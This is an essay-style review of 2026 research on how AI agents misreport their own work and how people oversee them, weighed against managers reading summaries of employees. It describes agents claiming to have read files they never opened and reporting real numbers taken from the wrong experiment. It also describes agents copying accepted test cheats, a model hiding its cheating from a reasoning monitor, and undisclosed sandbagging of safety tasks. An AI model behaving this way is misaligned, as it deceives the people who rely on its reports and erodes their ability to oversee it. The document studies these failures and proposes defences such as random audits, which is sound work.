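*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines an overclaim as a statement that the AI agent did work which its own record shows it did not do. The paper uses "omission" narrowly, for a report that leaves out that the work is incomplete but does not falsely claim that it is complete. It calls both misleading.

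An overclaim is about the AI agent's own actions, and the record that contradicts it is already in the text the model processes when it writes the report. This differs from a hallucination, which researchers judge against the source text or facts about the world. Giving the wrong release date for the customer's software, for example, would be a hallucination.

An overclaim also does not imply an intent to deceive. Researchers studying strategic deception typically give a model a goal to protect or a misdeed to conceal. Smyth and colleagues gave their AI agents neither, and they asked only whether the reported work took place, not whether the result was right. A manager can therefore reach the right conclusion from a false report, as would happen if none of the 140 unread reports mentions the fault.

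### How often twelve models overclaimed

In September 2026, Smyth and colleagues published OverclaimBench, a set of five long reviewing jobs for AI agents. The agents had to audit the security of a billing service, look for weaknesses in an infrastructure configuration, decide whether a payments service was ready for release, check 240 mathematical proofs, and turn 519 documents from a software team's backlog into a plan. The prompt asked them to describe the scope of their review. Every tool worked and no files were missing. The largest job filled only 76% of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) among the eight commercial models.

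The researchers tested those eight models and four open-weight ones, with 20 runs per job. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three jobs, which left 1,140 runs. A file counted as covered once the AI agent's context included one line found in no other file, so an agent that saw one such line of a long file got credit for the whole file. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then classified the reports from incomplete runs. When it repeated the task eight times, it gave the same verdict every time for 91% of the reports.

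| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 366 | 32.1% | |
| Admission | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Omission | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Overclaim | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

Agents did not complete 67.9% of runs, and they gave a misleading report in 80.4% of those, or more than half of all runs. The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 overclaimed in only 10% of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate of the twelve models, so a company that counted only false statements would have rated it the most honest. But it did not disclose the unfinished work in another 66%.

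In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. A subtler example is GPT-5.6-terra's report on the payments service, which correctly stated that the agent had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". But the agent had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't put its contents in the model's context. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the proofs line by line, and it described 113 unread ones as "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

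These rates apply to long, tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues found that smaller collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker. But their measure of coverage was lenient and probably missed some misleading reports. In 17.8% of the runs that covered every file, the agent read less than half of the lines, and the study counted none of those runs as misleading.

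### What the unread files contained

An unread file matters little if there is nothing important in it. To find out what readers of these reports would have missed, Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, such as a fraud alarm with its automatic response switched off. The table shows the share of planted defects that the reports did not mention:

| Kind of report | Planted defects missed |
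|---|---|
| Every file covered | 32.4% |
| Omission | 42.0% |
| Overclaim | 58.2% |
| Admission | 76.8% |

AI agents that overclaimed their coverage missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that covered every file. Differences between the jobs may explain part of the gap, because the comparison pools five jobs of varying difficulty and the kinds of report were not spread evenly across them. For example, the proof review had harder defects and more reports that admitted incomplete coverage, which helps to explain why these honest reports came with the worst results. Their readers at least knew that someone still had to check the remaining files, whereas a manager who rewarded the most thorough-sounding report would choose one that overclaimed.

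The AI agents missed defects mostly because they had not read all the relevant lines. They reported 83% of the defects whose relevant lines were all in their context, and 2% of the others. But some agents read a defect and still missed it. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof, some runs restated the bad step in its correct textbook form and approved it. In those reports, the model also said that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have reconstructed a familiar argument instead of checking the one it was given, but they did not establish this.

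They also suggest why agents overclaim. During training, a grader that looks only at the final report may score a confident claim of completion above an honest account of partial work. If so, AI agents adapt to what the grader can observe, much as employees would adapt to a digest under the fourth premise. OpenAI has blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. This doesn't prove that the training had no effect, because nobody tested the same models without it.

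### Reports from subagents

An AI agent can divide a job among subagents, which are further AI agents that each do part of it and report back. The main AI agent then becomes a principal too, because it has to judge work from other AI agents' accounts. Smyth and colleagues tested the effect with six models and 1,200 further runs. They told the AI agents in half of the runs to use subagents and forbade it in the other half. The last row of the table is calculated from their results:

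| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports, share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, share of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

The paper stresses that subagents do not improve honesty, which is true of the reviews that remained incomplete. But a principal who requires subagents will receive fewer misleading reports, because more of the reviews will be complete. When a review does have a gap, she will be even less likely to learn about it.

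One possible reason is that the main AI agent doesn't check what its subagents tell it. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Claude Opus 5, quoted by Smyth and colleagues, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". But in one release check, Claude Fable 5 used six subagents and reported that it had then compared every serious finding with the source code. That run covered all 221 files and found all four planted defects.

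### What happened in real coding sessions

The OverclaimBench jobs were realistic but artificial. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) instead took one report from each of 435 sessions in which developers worked with AI agents on their own public software projects. They compared each report's claims with the session record. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim contradicted the record or went beyond what it could support, and 100 of those reports contained two or more such claims.

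Yang and colleagues use a broader standard than OverclaimBench. They count a claim that a repair works as unfaithful if the record doesn't support it, even when the AI agent did carry out the repair, so the two rates aren't comparable. The 37% could be too low, because the researchers kept reports in the total even when they couldn't settle some of the claims. It may also not apply to private companies, because the developers were early adopters who had agreed to share their logs.

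To find out what kinds of false claims AI agents make, the researchers examined a separate set of 339 claims that AI agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated success. The rest misreported observations, gave faulty technical explanations, or credited real results to the wrong thing. The set includes only claims that users noticed, so errors that are hard to notice may be more common than these figures suggest.

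In one case, a developer reported that a program was failing because some database tables did not exist. The AI agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them, and reported that this change ensured the tables would exist before other parts of the program needed them. The developer restarted the server, got the same errors, and complained. The agent looked at the routine again and found that it split its database instructions into chunks and discarded any chunk that began with a comment. Every chunk did, so the routine had created no tables.

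The AI agent had made the edits it described. A developer who compared the report with the changed files would have found the new calls where they belonged, and could easily have concluded that the report was accurate. But the agent's claim about what the edits achieved was false, and the developer discovered that only by running the program.

In other cases too, AI agents did real work but made false claims about it. One merged the requested changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong copy of the project. Another reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had been run on the old version. If asked for evidence, either agent could have provided a genuine test result that did not support its claim.

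Uncertainty absorption also occurred between two AI agents. One agent asked the other to assess why a user's program was playing no sound. The assessment suggested that an audio component might not be receiving a signal. The final report to the user stated as fact that the component "doesn't carry audio data" and that this caused the silence, though no test had isolated the component as the cause.

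Correcting a false claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded computer time. A few long cases raise these averages, and the medians are three messages and 5.6 minutes. The time excludes pauses when users were reading, thinking and typing, so how much attention the corrections required is unknown. False claims that nobody challenged count as taking no time by this measure, although they may have done more damage.

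### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

AI agents now run experiments and write research papers about them. In *Into the Unknown*, a 2026 benchmark, nine AI agents each wrote one paper on each of 15 open research problems. An AI judge checked whether the papers matched the work, and only 21 of the 135 passed. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined what was wrong with the others. The judge had rarely found outright cheating, such as results typed directly into the code. More often, a paper's description was close to what the agent had done but inaccurate, such as reporting 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320.

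Alfaqeeh and colleagues then checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand and found that 53 lacked proper support. Six of these were missing from the AI agent's files. The other 47 were real values from a different experiment, measure or run. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are of this second kind. They did not design the sample to estimate what share of all reported numbers is unsupported.

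| What the paper reported | What the number was |
|---|---|
| The accuracy of the new method | The accuracy of the older method used for comparison |
| The size of an error | The standard deviation of errors in another experiment |
| How many more operations a method needs | The time one step took, in seconds |

A supervisor who searched the files for one of these numbers would find it, and might conclude that the agent had reported it correctly. She would have to know which experiment the number came from to discover the mistake.

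The benchmark also suggests that some models report more reliably than others. OpenAI's astra-6 passed the integrity test on 11 of the 15 problems, while six of the nine AI agents never passed. The judge was also an OpenAI model and might have favoured agents built on OpenAI models, but those agents still did better than the others when Alfaqeeh and colleagues had an Anthropic model judge 30 of the papers again. The Anthropic model passed 12 of those papers, while the OpenAI judge had passed six, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the pass rate.

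An AI agent's report can also match the record of what the agent did and still mislead readers about how much effort it made. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had done weaker work on some safety research tasks and had not disclosed this.

### How developers supervise coding agents

Whether false reports cause harm depends on whether supervisors catch them. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Developers often began supervising before the AI agent started the task, by setting up controls and agreeing on a plan with it. They also monitored it during the task and reviewed the result afterwards.

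The developers aimed to supervise efficiently rather than perfectly. They found AI-written code hard to review, and one of their shortcuts was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The interviews show that experienced people work this way, but not how many errors get through as a result.

Tests are better evidence than the AI agent's word, but they cover only the situations someone thought to include. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build other AI agents from a written description and let them practise on a few example cases. The resulting agents that scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples averaged 9.9 on new cases drawn from the same description, so a customer who tried only the examples would have accepted almost useless software.

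### Programmers who checked and still missed the defect

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested 36 people, most of whom rated themselves as intermediate Python programmers. Each used a coding agent on six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it failed the supplied tests, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers warned all participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

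Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. The six beginners fixed 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57%. The rate also ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the average depends as much on which defects the researchers chose as on the participants.

Participants who missed a defect seldom suspected it. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. A company would therefore learn very little about whether an AI agent's work was right by asking its staff how sure they were.

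The researchers traced each attempt to find where it went wrong:

| Stage reached | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check. In one task, the code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges minus refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. Participants had to think of that test, notice that the answer was wrong and repair the code.

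The third premise, that managers seldom test a summary against the record, does not hold for these participants, who made an extra check in 92% of attempts. They failed mostly because they checked the wrong thing. The support engineer's manager could likewise open three of the engineer's routine tickets, find that the digest described them correctly, and still not learn about the customer's fault.

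Feedback seems to have helped. After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. In the second half, more of their checks were relevant and they interpreted the results better, though they did not check more often. Practice or suspicion may also explain some of the improvement, since one participant concluded that there might be "a trap in the questions". Few supervisors get feedback this prompt and accurate on the reports they have accepted.

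A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks immediately after one with failing tests. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only one of 11. The second figure comes from just six people, so a larger experiment is needed before anyone can rely on this result. The tasks were also much shorter than real projects, and the researchers controlled what the coding agent produced.

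### A better display and more confidence in wrong answers

If people check the wrong things, a better display might direct them to the right ones. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) explores this idea in three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft AI agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

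In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once using the ordinary display, a long log of steps with summaries and screenshots. They got the wrong result in 16 of 31 completed attempts at the set tasks. One participant was ordering a pizza with two extra items. According to the log, the AI agent had added three items to the basket, and the participant believed this, although the browser showed only two. In another task, the AI agent had to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. For six participants, it failed to find the price for children and used an estimate instead. Only three of them noticed.

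The second study compared three shorter displays of finished tasks. When the AI agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a written explanation linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, which may explain some of the gap. But participants' comments also suggest a problem with the flowchart, as several who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the steps looked reasonable or logical. A flowchart shows the AI agent's plan, but the agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price.

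For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist and linked each item to the relevant part of the log. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary log and four with the new display. Half of the answers were wrong. The second row of the table is calculated from the averages in the paper:

| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, out of 48 | 35 | 37 |
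| Wrong answers caught, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants caught wrong answers faster with the new display, but they did not catch more of them. Their judgements were correct slightly more often because they rejected fewer right answers. They were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer.

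With only 12 participants, all of these estimates are rough. The 95% interval for the time saved includes zero, and the one for the rise in confidence only just excludes it. A modest improvement in accuracy is also possible. The study therefore can't establish that better displays fail to improve accuracy, but it gives a reason not to judge a display by how quickly or confidently people work with it.

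The design of the checklist may explain the extra confidence. The checklist was easier to read than the AI agent's log, but it was still a self-report. It showed a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had logged as met, so a wrong log entry produced a wrong tick. The researchers did this deliberately, because a real product that took its information from the agent would have the same problem.

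Many participants also used a browser to look up the answer themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have reduced the difference in accuracy between the two displays. Several participants said they would not go to such trouble in everyday life, particularly when little was at stake.

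## How far the comparison between employees and AI agents holds

A manager has the same limited time and attention whether she reads an AI summary about an employee or an AI agent's report on itself, so findings about how managers read summaries should apply fairly well to agents' reports. Findings about employees may not apply to agents, because those findings depend on what employees want, remember and fear.

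### An AI that describes itself

The same language model can be a good judge of other people's work and a worse judge of its own. When it writes the monthly digest, it describes the support engineer's work and gains nothing from a good or bad account, but an AI agent that reports on its search through 200 incident reports is describing its own work.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate the same actions when a user presented them in a fresh conversation and when they appeared as something the model had just produced. In a fresh conversation, a model scored a working code repair above a faulty one about 99 times in 100. When the model wrote and rated the code in the same response, the figure fell to 89, mainly because it gave faulty code higher marks. In some cases, Claude Opus 4 rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10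 for risk in a fresh conversation, and 0 when the leak was its own previous action.

Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, so the effect is unlikely to come from the model trying to protect its reputation. The effect was strongest when the model had actually just produced the action, and much weaker or absent when another model or a person had produced it. A company that tests an AI reviewer on other people's work will therefore overestimate how well the reviewer judges its own work.

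### What an interested reporter does to information

An employee who writes a self-evaluation has a stake in how his manager reads it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such a report can convey when the writer knows the facts and wants the reader to reach a somewhat different conclusion from the one she would reach if she knew them too. Economists call such reports cheap talk, because the writer can say anything without direct penalty and the reader can't verify it.

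Suppose the support engineer's year was worth something between 0 and 1, and his manager considers every value equally likely. She wants to give him the rating he deserves. He wants a rating 0.1 higher, but not much higher than that, because a very high rating would bring work he can't handle. If she believed whatever exact figure he reported, he would always add 0.1. She would learn to subtract it, he would have a reason to add more, and eventually she could no longer learn anything from his exact figures.

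A vaguer report can still work. Let him say only whether his year was below or above a cut-off *t*. She then gives him the middle of that range, which is *t*/2 or (1 + *t*)/2. For him to report the right range, an employee exactly at the cut-off must like both ratings equally. If *b* is the bias, the rating that employee wants is *t* + *b*, and it must lie halfway between the two:

*t* + *b* = ½ × [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2], which gives *t* = ½ − 2*b*

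With a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3 and the two ratings are 0.15 and 0.65. An employee whose year was worth 0.2 wants a rating of 0.3. Since 0.15 is closer to that than 0.65 is, he admits to a bad year. But an employee whose year was worth 0.9 can't distinguish himself from one whose year was worth 0.4, because both are rated 0.65.

| Bias | The most that a report can convey |
|---|---|
| 0 | The exact value |
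| 0.04 | One of four ranges, with cut-offs at 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51 |
| 0.08 | One of three ranges, with cut-offs at 0.01 and 0.35 |
| 0.1 | Below or above 0.3 |
| 0.25 or more | Nothing |

In the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, Dean (2017) derives the general rule that a report can distinguish *p* ranges only if 2*bp*(*p* − 1) is less than 1. Dean also notes that a worse outcome is always possible, in which the writer sends meaningless messages and the reader ignores them.

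The theoretical model doesn't explain why AI digests about employees omit details and change the tone. A language model with no stake in the engineer's rating has a bias of zero, so in theory its report could be exact.

AI agents don't seem to play this game the way the theory predicts either. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models the true value, a bias and the scoring rule, and collected 39,569 messages. The models usually stated the true value plus their bias. With a bias of 0.12, and excluding one model that often broke the required format, their messages conveyed about 82% of the available information on average, compared with the 18% that the theory allows. Telling the models to maximise their own score made almost no difference.

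People in laboratory versions of the game also reveal more than the theory predicts, though they reveal less as the bias grows. The models may have been open because the reader in this experiment was a statistical program that learned to subtract the exaggeration, and vagueness would have lowered their scores. Hasani Balyani and colleagues accept that their results don't show what models would do when vagueness is rewarded. They cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which programs that learned by playing the game tended to convey less information as the bias grew.

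Exaggeration does little harm if it is constant and the reader knows its size. AI agents' reports on long reviewing jobs were much less consistent. Some agents disclosed what they had left unread and others claimed to have read everything, so a manager can't correct for exaggeration by discounting every report equally.

### Motives, dispositions and training

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) make the case for the comparison in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. They argue that the economics of delegation applies when an AI agent knows things its principal doesn't and may have different aims, whether the principal is a person or another AI system.

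Economists distinguish two problems that can follow. Moral hazard is hidden action, as when an employee slacks off because nobody can see how hard he works. Adverse selection is hidden information, as when the seller of a used car knows it is defective. Rauba and colleagues classify an AI agent that secretly works against its principal as moral hazard, and one that behaves well in tests to win trust it will later abuse as adverse selection. Economists have remedies for both. For example, a gold miner on a fixed wage has little reason to dig hard, but a bonus for finding gold gives him one.

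Rauba and colleagues argue that the assumption of rationality may suit language models better than it suits people, because developers train models to optimise an objective. Their evidence that an agent's aims conflict with its principal's is weaker, since it comes largely from tests that gave models a reason to misbehave, such as a threat of replacement. Those tests show that an AI agent can act against its principal under pressure, but agents in the reviewing jobs overclaimed without any such pressure.

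Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, also treats a person and an AI system as principal and agent, but argues against reading human motives into the system. Game theory normally assumes that every player has beliefs and desires. When an AI system departs from what its principal wants, Hila attributes this less to an intention than to a disposition that comes from its data, settings and training. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) takes a similar view and applies it to incentives. Rewards and penalties work on people because people are self-interested, and AI agents arguably aren't. The problem with AI agents is often competence rather than motivation.

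A manager can know that a report may be wrong without settling whether AI agents have motives like an employee's, but the answer affects how she should respond. If they do, changing the stakes should change their reports. The cheap-talk experiment doesn't settle whether it does. The models exaggerated more when their bias was larger, but whether the prompt stressed their own score or honesty made little difference, and the stakes were only points in a game.

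Developers can change an AI agent's disposition by training it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, found that GPT-5.5 revealed a user's budget to the other side in a rental negotiation. They then trained small models to protect such information, which reduced leaks by 31 to 44 percentage points. The study concerns what AI agents tell outsiders, so it doesn't show that similar training would make their reports to the principal more honest. But it suggests that the remedy lies mostly with developers, who control most of the rewards that shape an AI agent, whereas the support engineer's manager can influence him through his rating and bonus.

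### When AI agents see a cheat accepted

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether AI agents adapt to what a system accepts even though they have no bonus or promotion to gain. Having no such reward might seem to exempt them from the second half of the fourth premise. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting each session as a separate agent.

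Each AI agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and gave agents a way to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected. In some experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, with each piece labelled accepted or rejected. All the results in this table come from one model, gpt-5.6-luna, but from several experiments with slightly different instructions.

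| What the AI agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Some AI agents cheated without a teammate's example. When Vaid told single agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Only four of 68 cheated when they weren't told this, but those agents worked in teams with an empty record rather than alone.

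Vaid compares the agents to people, who break rules more readily after seeing others do so with approval. Changing only the label on a cheat changed how often agents copied it, which supports the comparison. But agents could also learn from the cheat how to pass a test that honest code couldn't pass, which would explain why many copied it even when it was labelled rejected in the record.

The effect varied by model. When the models could see one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. For a smaller test in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. Claude Code neither copied nor removed the cheat in any run. So even if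 a company chooses an AI agent that doesn't imitate cheats, old ones could remain in its code.

The habit of cheating faded when a new session began. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%. An employee who learns that handling easy tickets is rewarded still remembers it next month, whereas an AI agent may need the shared record to keep the habit.

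Shared records can spread cheating quickly outside such simple tasks too. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes AI agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. The platform added every accepted proof to a common library, where other agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones. The evidence from a real incident is less clear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that unwanted behaviour spread through a message board, but also that agents would probably have found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

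These experiments support the claim that AI agents adapt to what a system accepts, even though they have no career to protect. They don't test written reports, because an automatic check usually decided what to accept. Training poses the longer-term risk, because it can make an adaptation permanent. Vaid describes work by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning and penalised signs of cheating during training. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it.

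### Complete logs and repeat runs

Some of the support engineer's best work may leave no record, such as the conversation in which he calmed an angry customer. An AI agent's log is far more complete. A principal can also rerun the agent's task from the same files, which isn't possible with the engineer's work in March.

Rauba and colleagues answer that observing everything an agent does would still take too long. If reading the log takes longer than doing the task, there is little point in delegating it. The log also leaves out the calculations inside the model, and the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produced its answer. The first premise therefore still holds for AI agents, but mainly because they take too many actions for a manager to read, and not because the actions are hidden, as some of an employee's work is.

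Repeating a task helps only with errors that vary between runs. Suppose an AI agent misses a certain defect 40% of the time. If the misses are random, three runs will all miss it about 6% of the time. But if the model always misses a defect, a hundred runs of the same model won't find it. Different employees are less likely to share the same blind spot.

Copies of a model can still check each other's work in some cases. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiment was gpt-5.6-luna, the same model that readily cheated, yet it approved only one of 172 cheats. This fits what Khullar and colleagues found, that models judge an action more accurately when it isn't their own. A second copy is therefore more useful for catching a broken rule it can recognise than for finding a defect the model doesn't understand.

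### The five premises side by side

| Premise | AI digest about an employee | AI agent's report on itself | Does the premise carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Managers judge mostly from accounts | Some work leaves no record | The log is nearly complete but too long to read | Yes, but less inevitably |
| 2. The account changes the facts and their tone | The model selects and rewords | The model also tends to overstate success | Yes, and more strongly |
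| 3. Managers seldom check | They check some accounts, mostly when suspicious | Programmers often check, but look at the wrong thing | Only in a weaker form |
| 4. Rewards follow the account, and those judged adapt | Employees adapt over months and remember | Some AI agents adapt within one task, and training can make it last | Yes, and faster, but it depends on the model |
| 5. The intermediary settles much of the outcome | The employee can dispute the digest | The AI agent has little reason to dispute its own report | Yes, where neither tests nor the log settle the matter |

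The second premise is stronger when the comparison is with a digest that an AI writes about someone else. Nobody appears to have compared employees' self-evaluations with a complete log of what they did, so it is unknown whether AI agents overstate their work more than employees do.

The third premise changes the most. Programmers who worked with a coding agent nearly always made an extra check but missed most of the hidden defects. Managers of AI agents may also have fewer social reasons to avoid checking. Some managers avoided an algorithm's low ratings because they worried about their relationship with the employee, and sending back an AI agent's work carries no such risk. This is an inference, since no experiment seems to have directly compared managing employees with managing AI agents.

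For the fifth premise, the support engineer's ability to object is a real safeguard. He knows about the customer's fault, and a low rating gives him a reason to mention it. An AI agent loses nothing when it gets no credit for good work, so it has no such reason to speak up. A manager can question it, but models often agree with a user who is wrong. If she suggests it skipped some files and it apologises, she still has to check the log to find out whether it did.

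AI agents can report problems when they have a way to do so, as Claude Opus 5.5 did with the faulty tests. But a report doesn't help if nobody acts on it. In the DeepMind case, according to Vaid, some agents reported the cheating but had no tools to stop it.

The lack of a dispute matters less when a summary overstates someone's work, because employees mostly object to errors that hurt them. If the digest credited the engineer with work he hadn't done, he might well keep quiet, though he would have to consider the shame of being found out and that colleagues would remember it. An AI agent that starts a new conversation doesn't remember last month's false report unless someone tells it, so the company has to keep that history itself.

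## Which checks keep a summary honest

A company can keep a history of an AI agent's false reports, or of wrong pages in a manager's digest, only if somebody finds them. The simplest check is to pick some accounts at random and compare them with the record. Random choice matters because people mostly check what looks odd, and many false accounts look normal. Yang and colleagues also recommend checking coding agents' reports routinely, because the false claims in their cases were discovered only when a user challenged them.

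### What random checks can find

Suppose that a share *p* of all accounts is faulty and somebody checks *n* of them at random. Each check has a probability of 1 − *p* of landing on a sound account, so:

chance of finding at least one faulty account = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of accounts that are faulty | Chance that five checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 90% | 7 |
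| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 2% | 9.6% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 598 |

The first row uses the share of coding reports in which Yang's team found an unfaithful claim. A developer who checks five such reports will probably learn that they are unreliable. Where serious errors are rare, five checks will probably miss them, so a clean result proves little. After five clean checks, the true share could still be as high as 45%, because at that share five checks in a row would find nothing about 5% of the time.

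The formula is also accurate only if the checker recognises every fault. In a test by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed only 39% of silent defects. If a checker notices 40% of faults, five checks in the first row have a 55% chance of finding a fault, and the third row requires 373 checks instead of 149.

The support engineer's manager receives only 144 pages a year, so even checking them all would leave her short of the 149 needed. A company with 100 such managers produces 14,400 pages, and 149 is about 1% of them. Checking ten sentences per page at five minutes each would take 124 hours, or about 75 minutes a year per manager. Random audits are therefore more practical for the company, which can use them to decide whether to trust the tool. They won't correct many pages, because if 2% are wrong, the audit will find about three of the 288 wrong pages, probably not including the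 engineer's.

To catch rare, serious errors, the company should also check the pages where a mistake would do the most harm, such as every page used in deciding to dismiss someone or refuse a promotion. Yang and colleagues give similar advice for software. In one of their cases, an AI agent reported that a fix was already in a set of changes, but the developers had merged those changes more than an hour before the fix existed. Anyone who relied on that report to release the software would have released it without the fix. Some checks should still be random, because people seldom dispute decisions based on a page that flatters an employee.

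### Claims that carry their evidence

An account is quicker to check when it shows where each claim comes from. Yang and colleagues propose that an AI agent claiming success should name the version of the work it means, the conditions of any test, the supporting record, and what remains unverified. One agent ran a tool that looks for errors in code, kept only the output line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied", and reported "All clean". The line shows that the check ran but doesn't rule out errors, and a later check found one. A reader who saw the line beside the claim could have noticed that it didn't support "All clean".

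In the engineer's digest, the line "Replied slowly on two urgent cases" would link to both tickets and show his reply times next to the team's usual times. His manager could then see whether "slowly" meant 20 minutes or two days.

The evidence for such links is mixed. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who saw passages from the source accepted far fewer wrong answers than people who saw an AI's explanation. So a link should lead to the record, not to more AI text. But people who used a checklist linked to an AI agent's log caught no more wrong answers than people with the ordinary log. A link can also lead to real evidence for a different claim, as when AI agents took real numbers from the wrong experiment. Yang and colleagues did not test whether their format improves readers' decisions.

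### Saying what nobody examined

Links let a manager check only what a summary mentions. The summary could end with a line such as "Covers tickets and team chat. Does not cover phone calls, direct messages or customer visits," so that the manager knows where else to look. An AI agent could similarly report that it opened 60 of 200 files.

Ordinary software should produce that line from the log, because AI agents often give a misleading account of their own coverage.

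If training penalises only false claims, an AI agent can do well by claiming less, which could encourage a vague and useless disclaimer on every page. Yang and colleagues suggest testing this with three reports on the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate and one that hedges too much. All three should get the same credit for the work but different scores for the reporting. In one of their cases, an AI agent said it had added a pop-up explanation in seven places, but for one of them, a button on a chart, it had only done the preparation. An accurate correction would flag the button and keep the other six. Withdrawing the whole claim would also remove the error, but it would hide the work done on those six.

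Stating which records the model processed doesn't ensure that the summary includes what matters. The model may have processed every ticket about the fault affecting the customer and still left the fault out.

### FaithDetector

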